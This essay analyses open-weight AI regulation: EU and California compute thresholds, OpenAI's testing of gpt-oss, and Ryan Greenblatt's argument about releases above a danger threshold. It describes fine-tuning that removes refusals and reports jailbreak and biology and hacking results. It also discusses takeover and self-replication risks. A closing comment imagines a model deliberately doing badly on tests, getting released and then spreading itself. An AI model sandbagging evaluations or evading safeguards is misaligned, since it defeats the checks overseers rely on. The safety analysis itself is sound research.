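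On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An order to withdraw an open model would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

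The EU also amended the Act in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change alters the compute threshold or the open-source exemption. The ban addresses the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest added risk from open models, without restricting general-purpose weights.

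It is surprisingly hard to say which leading open-weight models are above the line. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* cites an early count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 25 models above 10^25 operations, open and closed. One was Mistral Large 2, whose weights are public. For newer models, people outside the company usually have to estimate. A common rule of thumb is

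C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute for the main training run, N is the number of parameters that the model uses to process each token (a word or part of one), and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8×10^25 training operations, almost four times the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

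DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3. Özcan and colleagues point out that by mid-2025 an updated R1 was outperforming Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as potentially high-risk for weapons of mass destruction, on aggregate benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so this does not prove that R1 was dangerous. Still, the Act presumes systemic risk for the older Llama model but, if the estimate is roughly right, not for R1.

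Whether the leading models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, face the Act's systemic-risk duties depends on details of their training. The Act counts the operations used in training, but 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that frontier Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters must meet the full duties. DeepSeek-V3 shows how far the two measures can diverge. The Commission has not published a full list of the more than 30 companies that received its requests, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

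### Compute as a proxy for danger

Lawmakers chose compute because it is practical. A developer can calculate it before training, and so knows which rules will apply before spending the money. Outsiders can check it too, since large training runs need large data centres. SB 1047 would have required the operators of those data centres to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. With a capability threshold, the developer learns whether a model is above the line only after paying to train it, and the tests can be wrong.

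Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, though. More developers train harmless models above the line as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods let others reach dangerous abilities below it. The Act requires the Commission to update its threshold for such changes, but a single number cannot fix both problems, because raising it would exempt more harmless open models and also miss more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

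California's cost requirement dealt only with the first problem. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face feared that startups and universities would soon exceed the bill's compute threshold. But to be covered, a model also had to cost $100 million to train, a figure adjusted only for inflation. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. A developer could then use up to twice as much compute without facing any duties. This would have protected small open-weight developers, but it would also have left more capable models untested each year.

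A compute threshold also does not measure what a model has learned. Suppose two developers train open models with the same amount of compute, but one first filters dangerous biology out of the training data. Both models fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold determined which models developers could publish, it would give them no reason to filter.

The case for a compute threshold is much stronger when, as in SB 1047, it decides only which models need testing. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some tests and paperwork, but can still release the weights afterward. The more serious error is missing a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody has to test it. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting the threshold low, or by keeping the power, as the Commission does, to add particular models. Both remedies would subject more open-weight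 developers to the rules, and the second would also bring back some of the uncertainty that a compute threshold is supposed to remove.

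## OpenAI's gpt-oss release of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reports that the release followed several delays for more safety testing. Compute thresholds like those in California's bill and the EU's AI Act would probably not have required that testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the run could not have used much more than 7.5×10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold of 10^25.

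OpenAI tested the larger model under its Preparedness Framework and described the results in the model card and a research paper. Together they give an unusually full account of how a leading AI company decided a model was safe enough to publish.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one can run on a machine with 16 GB. Both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Fortune (2025) that companies releasing such models want to be useful to the public while limiting the risk to their business. OpenAI cited medicine as one area that could benefit, especially in places where cost or privacy rules out a closed model. On a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, close to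 the 59.8% of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models.

### Three questions

OpenAI set out to answer three questions about the larger model:

1. Does it reach High capability as released, in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement?
2. Could an attacker bring it to High in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, by training it further?
3. Would its release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

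OpenAI answered no to all three. It did no extra training for self-improvement because the model was far from High in that area and, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a little more training was unlikely to change that. All of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

The first question matters least for an open model, since attackers can modify it. In one test, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to about 98–99% of requests that used a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). After some further training, it refused almost nothing. On a set of long questions about making biological weapons, the original model scored zero because it always refused. Removing the refusals was enough to raise its score to 62.5%.

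Wallace and colleagues criticise the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. The problem probably gets worse as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured dangerous capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards, and found that the difference increased with model size.

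OpenAI went beyond the basic rule of conditional openness by also asking whether a model below its High capability threshold might still advance other open models in a dangerous field. It used the marginal-risk standard as an additional check on a model already judged to be below the threshold, whereas critics usually fear that developers will use the standard to excuse a dangerous model. OpenAI did not say whether a yes would have stopped the release.

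### The assumed attacker

OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by trying to make it as dangerous as they could themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had strong machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

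The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to do well at biology using the web and another to do well at hacking using a computer terminal. OpenAI kept these versions private and described the training only in outline, to avoid giving attackers instructions.

Although the High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, it makes sense to assume such a capable attacker because one skilled group can do the training and post the result online for novices to download. People had already published "uncensored" versions of several other open models.

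The assumptions also leave out some actors, such as governments, which could spend far more than a few million dollars. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. The tests did not cover this case, although someone could misuse the start-up's model too.

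*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers should write down their assumptions about attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. It lists six things to specify about an attacker, including money, technical skill, knowledge of the field and time. OpenAI was fairly clear about money and technical skill but set no limit on time. That gap is hard to close for an open-weight model because the weights stay available while training methods improve.

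### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on four biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and another has long questions about biological weapons. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain how to fix a mistake in a laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has the same task, but its 52 procedures are ones that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

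The table below shows percentage scores that Papernotes transcribed from the paper's charts in its summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI removed o3's refusals and gave it web access, but tested the other companies' models without web access or extra training.

| Test | gpt-oss before extra training | gpt-oss after | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | Human experts |
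|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| Long questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

The expert scores are not directly comparable. The 80% expert score on tacit knowledge is for the answers that experts chose most often, so it reflects their combined judgement. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the table beat that. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%, above all the models. The TroubleshootingBench figure is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates.

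After the extra training, gpt-oss trailed o3 on all four tests, though only slightly on two. According to the paper's text, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but in the charted scores it is 1.2 points behind. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall result.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web access. The specialist biology training then added 0.3 points on tacit knowledge, 4.6 on the long questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. Either the model had little capability left to draw out or OpenAI's training data was not good enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills.

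OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with risks from biotechnology, on four further tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access, which they tested using a Perplexity search product apparently built on R1. In the charted scores, however, the trained gpt-oss led that product by 3 to 5 points on three tests but trailed it by more than 8 on virology, so its average lead over all four was only about one point.

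The extra training made gpt-oss worse at virology. It scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed, and 36.4% after web access and biology training. An attacker could use the better version for each task, so a worst-case estimate should take the highest score on each test. Here even the higher score was below the 44.8% of the product based on R1.

SecureBio also tested the model by hand and gave it longer tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, the model generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable and less thorough than o3. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI ran those comparisons itself.

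### The effect of removing biology data

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biosecurity material from its training data and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the cuts, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cuts. Gpt-oss was not noticeably worse at biology, which suggests that the cuts did not work.

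This seems to conflict with the work by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found filtering much more effective than safeguards added after training. But halving a dataset is much weaker than removing the dangerous part of it, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

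Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data, which would be reassuring. However, they did not test this, and they list the possibility of restoring the filtered documents among their study's limitations. Other developers need to test whether reducing biology data makes a model safer, because announcing the reduction is not evidence that it does.

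### Results in hacking

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, and tested it on separate challenges at professional level. The trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, and no model did so without help.

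There was little for the extra training to unlock, because the original model never refused a hacking task and web access rarely helped. It mostly failed through mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning an approach that was working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

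OpenAI did not measure human performance on these tests, though it expected a professional to complete all five simulated attacks. It also did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking, so the claim that the release would not advance open models applies only to biology. Still, the evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold is stronger for hacking than for biology, because failing every simulated attack leaves much more room for error than trailing o3 by a point or two on a knowledge test.

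The result was likely to become outdated quickly, however. If the models failed mainly because they planned poorly and gave up too soon, general improvements in planning and persistence would also make them better at hacking, even if no developer trained them for it.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its methods. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

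In its own published account, METR said OpenAI had given it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had put through similar training. The two organisations also met to discuss the methods. METR could suggest additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days.

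In the review, METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of them. On METR's advice, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and added training examples in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also separately reported the model's results with refusals removed, so readers could distinguish refusal from inability.

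METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI to say clearly what would make a model High, for example which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal what they were or how it had set them. METR asked OpenAI to open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future, suggesting that a company could publish them or share them with reviewers before each round of testing.

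METR did not endorse the release. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether the thresholds were right. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

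So outsiders had a real chance to improve the tests, but the most important judgement, where the threshold lay, remained with OpenAI.

### How close o3 was to the threshold

OpenAI's case in biology relied heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall even after the extra training, so gpt-oss should be below High too. This reasoning is sound if the judgement about o3 was right and the tests measured the abilities that matter.

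METR describes o3 as near OpenAI's High threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's classification of o3, and therefore of gpt-oss, seemed to depend heavily on that one test.

OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it captures real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that this would leave a major gap. The test is worth having because a novice trying to make a pathogen would probably need help when experiments fail, but spotting an error in a written procedure is only part of that help. TroubleshootingBench gave OpenAI some independent support, since o3 also fell short of strong experts there.

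The size of the safety margin therefore depends on the test. On ProtocolQA, the trained gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 and almost 26 below the higher expert score. On tacit knowledge, it scored about 1 point below o3 and 4 below the experts' combined answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each gap should count without the company's criteria.

On 17 July, less than three weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI had also released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web. It was already treating that model as High in biology, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge made the biology tests especially important. But they did not include ChatGPT Agent in their biology comparisons, so the published results don't show how far gpt-oss was from a model that OpenAI treated as High.

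A company that is unsure about a closed model can rate it High as a precaution, add safeguards and still release it. A precautionary High rating would have prevented OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss. A company that wants to publish an open model thus has more reason to rate it below High when in doubt. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but it is hard to check because the criteria are unpublished.

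A stricter rule would require positive evidence that an open model is below the threshold, with a margin for capabilities the tests missed. OpenAI's experiments provide some of this evidence, since its researchers tried hard to make the model fail. But such tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that the *Taxonomy* quotes. OpenAI's results support the claim that it could not turn gpt-oss into a High model in 2025, but they don't establish that nobody ever will.

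### The comparison with other open models

The comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking is flawed because OpenAI gave those models no extra biology training. Wallace and colleagues say this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. But the flaw makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more convincing, because with the same training the rivals would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have appeared to add less risk.

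The same fact is less reassuring about absolute risk. If malicious training could make the rivals considerably more dangerous, these already available models posed a risk that their ordinary scores did not reflect. The tests did not establish whether Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking could have reached the High threshold with such training.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was still working. OpenAI says these newer models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly improve on the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a little sooner, the same model would have looked like a larger step forward.

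Models with similar scores may also differ in how easy they are to use. DeepSeek R1 is much larger than gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single chip. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison does not account for ease of fine-tuning and use.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI did not estimate the expected harm from this, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has tried to do. The researchers also warned that small increases from successive open releases could add up to High or Critical capability.

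### After gpt-oss

Later in 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes them as versions of gpt-oss trained to classify content. A developer writes a policy, and the model judges whether a message or conversation complies with it. Companies that run open-weight models can use them to build some of the protections that OpenAI provides for its own products. They don't stop attackers, who can leave them out. Because OpenAI built them from weights that were already public, they probably added little to the risk of misuse.

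Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it has not had to make this kind of case for an open release.

OpenAI would find it much harder to make the gpt-oss argument for its newer models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models covered, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. Less than a year earlier, its researchers had described the best released models as well below High in hacking.

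Under the standard that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, even Luna would be too capable to publish. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that continuing to release them safely would probably take new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. They also called for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

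OpenAI's two standards could also conflict. In 2025, gpt-oss was both below High and close to what other open models could do. Once another company has published a model above High, an equally capable one from OpenAI might add very little risk but still fail the standard based on the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider both absolute and marginal risk, but they don't say which should prevail when the two conflict.

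## Ryan Greenblatt's argument for tolerating releases above the threshold

OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss rules out open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he argues that people whose main worry is AI takeover shouldn't campaign against such models, even though he expects them to kill about 100,000 people a year. By takeover he means that future systems, able to do all human intellectual work, seize control of the world and perhaps kill most or all people.

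Greenblatt published the essay on 9 June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic science education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, but Greenblatt thought other companies probably had models with this ability or soon would, and he considered what safety advocates should do if someone released the weights of one. He concluded that the release would probably prevent more deaths than it caused, because it would help researchers and the public prepare for much more dangerous systems later.

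### The estimate of 100,000 deaths

Greenblatt compares a world where models at this level are available with open weights to one where nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards. He estimates that the first would have about 100,000 more deaths a year "in expectation", although in most years nothing would happen. Nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

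These figures don't quite fit together. An added chance of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To get 100,000 from pandemics of that size, the added chance has to be

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

or about 1 in 300 each year. Part of the total may instead come from pandemics worse than COVID, since Greenblatt stresses that rare, extreme events account for much of the harm. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would attempt a biological attack and have at least a little competence, which nobody knows.

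A reader commenting on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on the EA Forum compared Greenblatt's figure with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics. The reader estimated that from 1900 to 2023 these killed an average share of humanity equivalent to 2.36 million people a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4%. A reply mentioned more formal estimates, based on expert surveys, that were not yet public.

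Two papers now formally estimate how much AI could raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% a year to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

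| Estimate | Added chance per year | Deaths per outbreak | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, using 0.1% | 0.1 points | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Greenblatt, using his total | 0.33 points | 30 million | 100,000 |
| GovAI | 0.85 points | about 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |
| Expert survey | 1.2 points | at least 100,000 | at least 1,200 |

Greenblatt believed that relevant experts would give estimates similar to his. Experts have put the chance of an outbreak higher than he did, but the epidemics in GovAI's estimate are much smaller, so its expected death toll is about an eighth of his. The survey would match his toll if the average outbreak killed around 8 million people. Neither study separates open models from closed ones, so both probably overstate how much risk publishing the weights would add.

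Greenblatt also estimates the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, using a value of $1–10 million per death that is meant to include wider economic damage. For ordinary benefits to offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with closed access to the same models. He doubts they would. If takeover were not a concern, he would consider these releases harmful on balance.

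### What researchers can do with the weights

An outside researcher who can only send messages to a closed model sees little beyond its answers. With the weights, the researcher can record the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a sentence, and look for patterns that go with behaviour such as lying. The researcher can then change those numbers to test whether a pattern causes the behaviour. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden flaw and check whether a safety test finds it. They can study what a model is able to do by using a version with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did privately with gpt-oss.

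This benefit is widely accepted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) requires direct access to a model's parameters, and that open weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes open models as easier to study. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the Inkling models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that safe open models put safety work "in many hands". The company releases its models in stages and doesn't argue for publishing dangerous ones.

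Greenblatt goes further by counting the research as a reason to tolerate a dangerous model. As a second benefit, he expects open models to make more people realise what AI can do, which could help society prepare for takeover and other dangers, such as a small group using AI to carry out a coup.

He also notes that open weights help researchers outside the big companies make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. Open weights might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment, but he regards this as more speculative.

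Greenblatt says the research benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. His argument therefore depends partly on companies not providing that access, which Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a substitute for publishing weights. A company that opposed dangerous open releases could weaken the case for them by letting outside researchers fine-tune its own models and examine their internals.

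### The break-even point

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%. He doesn't calculate how much open weights would have to reduce it to make up for 100,000 deaths, but it is easy to work out. With about eight billion people alive,

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00125%

If takeover killed everyone, reducing its probability by 0.00125 percentage points, for instance from 30% to 29.99875%, would offset a year of these deaths. Greenblatt expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, which means that some people would survive a takeover. On his figures, the reduction would therefore have to be slightly larger, at least 0.0019 points. If defences against biological attacks took ten years to catch up, it would have to be ten times as large, but still only about 0.02 points.

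Someone much less worried about takeover could accept the same argument. If the chance of takeover were 1% and takeover killed everyone, open weights would have to remove only 1/800 of that risk to offset a year of deaths.

However, nobody can measure a change this small. Forecasters disagree widely even about more familiar dangers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, most of them biosecurity or virology experts, to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and another quarter were 1% or higher.

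Open weights may not reduce the risk of takeover. If they sped up AI development enough to raise the risk by 0.00125 points, they would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them out. Because the break-even point is so low, the argument depends almost entirely on whether open weights raise or lower the risk overall. Greenblatt thinks they probably lower it, but says this depends on "tricky quantitative questions" that he doesn't try to answer in the essay. An opponent who assumed that they raise it could use the same arithmetic to make an equally strong case against open weights.

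### Where he would draw the line

Greenblatt does think that some models are too dangerous to publish. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can do either of two things:

- Significantly accelerate AI research. He suggests a speed-up of about 1.5 times in the development of better algorithms, so that a year's work would take eight months.
- Replicate and adapt on their own, which means copying themselves to new computers, obtaining what they need to keep running, and adjusting to obstacles.

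Both abilities are directly relevant to takeover. Below this level, Greenblatt can argue that a lower risk of takeover justifies accepting deaths from biological attacks. Once open weights spread either ability, they probably also increase the risk of takeover, so that justification no longer applies.

He is less certain about a third level, at which models significantly speed up research into new biological weapons and could help people make something worse than any known pathogen. This level resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, while the models he would tolerate are around its High threshold. He therefore accepts open releases below a threshold, but his threshold is much higher than OpenAI's.

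He also objects to releases that reveal important training methods that rival developers don't already know. He could become more supportive of releases if researchers basically solved AI misalignment, though he would still worry about models that could automate biological research.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to publish models this capable, so he didn't consider preventing such releases a priority for advocates. That forecast may not hold for long. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6–12 months behind the best closed ones, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, estimates about six months. An open developer could therefore face this decision within a year of a closed model reaching the threshold. Greenblatt acknowledged that a developer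 might underestimate its model, or publish it for commercial reasons, such as increasing demand for products it sells that people use with the model.

### Why he doesn't campaign for either side

Greenblatt thinks these releases would probably do more good than harm, but he won't campaign for them. He describes them as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and thinks advocates have better uses for their time. He also says a company would be acting aggressively if it decided on its own to publish a model with a reasonable chance of being above the threshold. He would see it differently if an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

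His advice against opposing the releases is partly political. Open models are popular with groups whose support safety advocates may need later, so a fight over them would be politically damaging, and he thinks winning it would probably make takeover more likely. His advice covers advocacy such as lobbying, op-eds and organised campaigns, but he doesn't object to people saying they consider a release unacceptably dangerous.

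He would hold companies to the promises they have already made. If a company has said that it won't publish models above a certain threshold, advocates should object if it publishes one anyway or quietly weakens the rule. They should also criticise poor testing and misleading claims about safety. But he advises them not to ask a company that is still writing its policy to include such a rule. This approach could discourage companies from making promises, because a developer that had promised nothing would face less criticism for the same release.

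Greenblatt would still ask any company that publishes a model at this level to test it properly and filter virology out of its training data. He guesses that filtering could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which would lower his estimate of 100,000 deaths to between 33,000 and 50,000. He also wants these companies to push publicly for better screening by firms that sell synthetic DNA, including serious checks on who their customers are. He thinks better screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not from models that help develop new weapons.

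Greenblatt's position offers more than ordinary conditional openness to people who see AI safety as an excuse to concentrate power, because developers wouldn't face a campaign against releasing some models that OpenAI's rule would keep closed. But his tolerance may not last. He would change his mind as models improved, and better access to closed models would remove one of his main reasons for tolerating open ones.

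### His verdict on gpt-oss

Greenblatt tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss in August 2025. He expected it to save lives in the long run but to cause roughly 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, so he was reluctant to endorse it strongly. He gave a 25% chance that the larger model would turn out to have met OpenAI's High threshold for biological and similar weapons. He gave a 35% chance for o3, the closed model that OpenAI's comparison relied on.

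A 25% chance of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected 25,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate of 2,000 is much lower because it counts only the deaths gpt-oss would add when other companies were also publishing capable models. He said the estimate would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful as OpenAI. He still thought the overall danger of models this capable mattered more than the small amount each one adds, because developers who consider only the added danger can end up in a race to the bottom.

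Greenblatt considered OpenAI's tests reasonable and liked its use of outside reviewers, but he didn't think the results ruled out High capability. He suspected that OpenAI's filtering of biology data had done very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. As for benefits, he expected Redwood and similar organisations to use the model in their research.

One commenter thought gpt-oss posed almost no risk, because it did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones and often made things up. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that written tests miss manual skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample.

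The non-profit Active Site has since tested laboratory skills directly. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people spent up to eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks with little instruction. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Parry and colleagues report that 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, which resemble steps in reconstructing a virus, compared with 5.2% of the AI group. Those percentages represent only about five and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed.

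If the best closed models of mid-2025 gave novices no detectable help, gpt-oss probably didn't give them much either, and Greenblatt's 25% now looks too high. His estimate of 100,000 deaths is less affected, because it concerns models that do help. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is close to the 0.33 implied by Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, though the forecasters also counted outbreaks much smaller than COVID.

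The trial is weak evidence about current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Open models have improved as well. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on biology tasks by RAND, a research organisation. The models tested included DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, and the newsletter's writer was surprised by how well the open-weight models did.

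### Objections to the estimate and the trade-off

Some commenters on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* thought the estimate of deaths was too high. One pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them, which suggests that few people want to kill as many as possible. Someone replied that such people are indeed rare, but that a handful of slightly competent attempts would produce the low probabilities in the essay. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

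Another objection is that biological attacks could make takeover more likely. One commenter argued that COVID had made societies more reactive and worse at making decisions, and that a wave of bioterrorism might do the same just when governments needed to deal with advanced AI. The commenter also worried about states such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model from scratch but could fine-tune one for dangerous purposes. Both effects would offset the reduction in takeover risk that Greenblatt expects from open weights. Since the break-even point is so low, even a small offset could reverse his conclusion.

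Another commenter feared that a powerful model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, be released as harmless, and then spread by itself. Greenblatt's higher threshold would not prevent this, because the developer would not know that the model had exceeded it.

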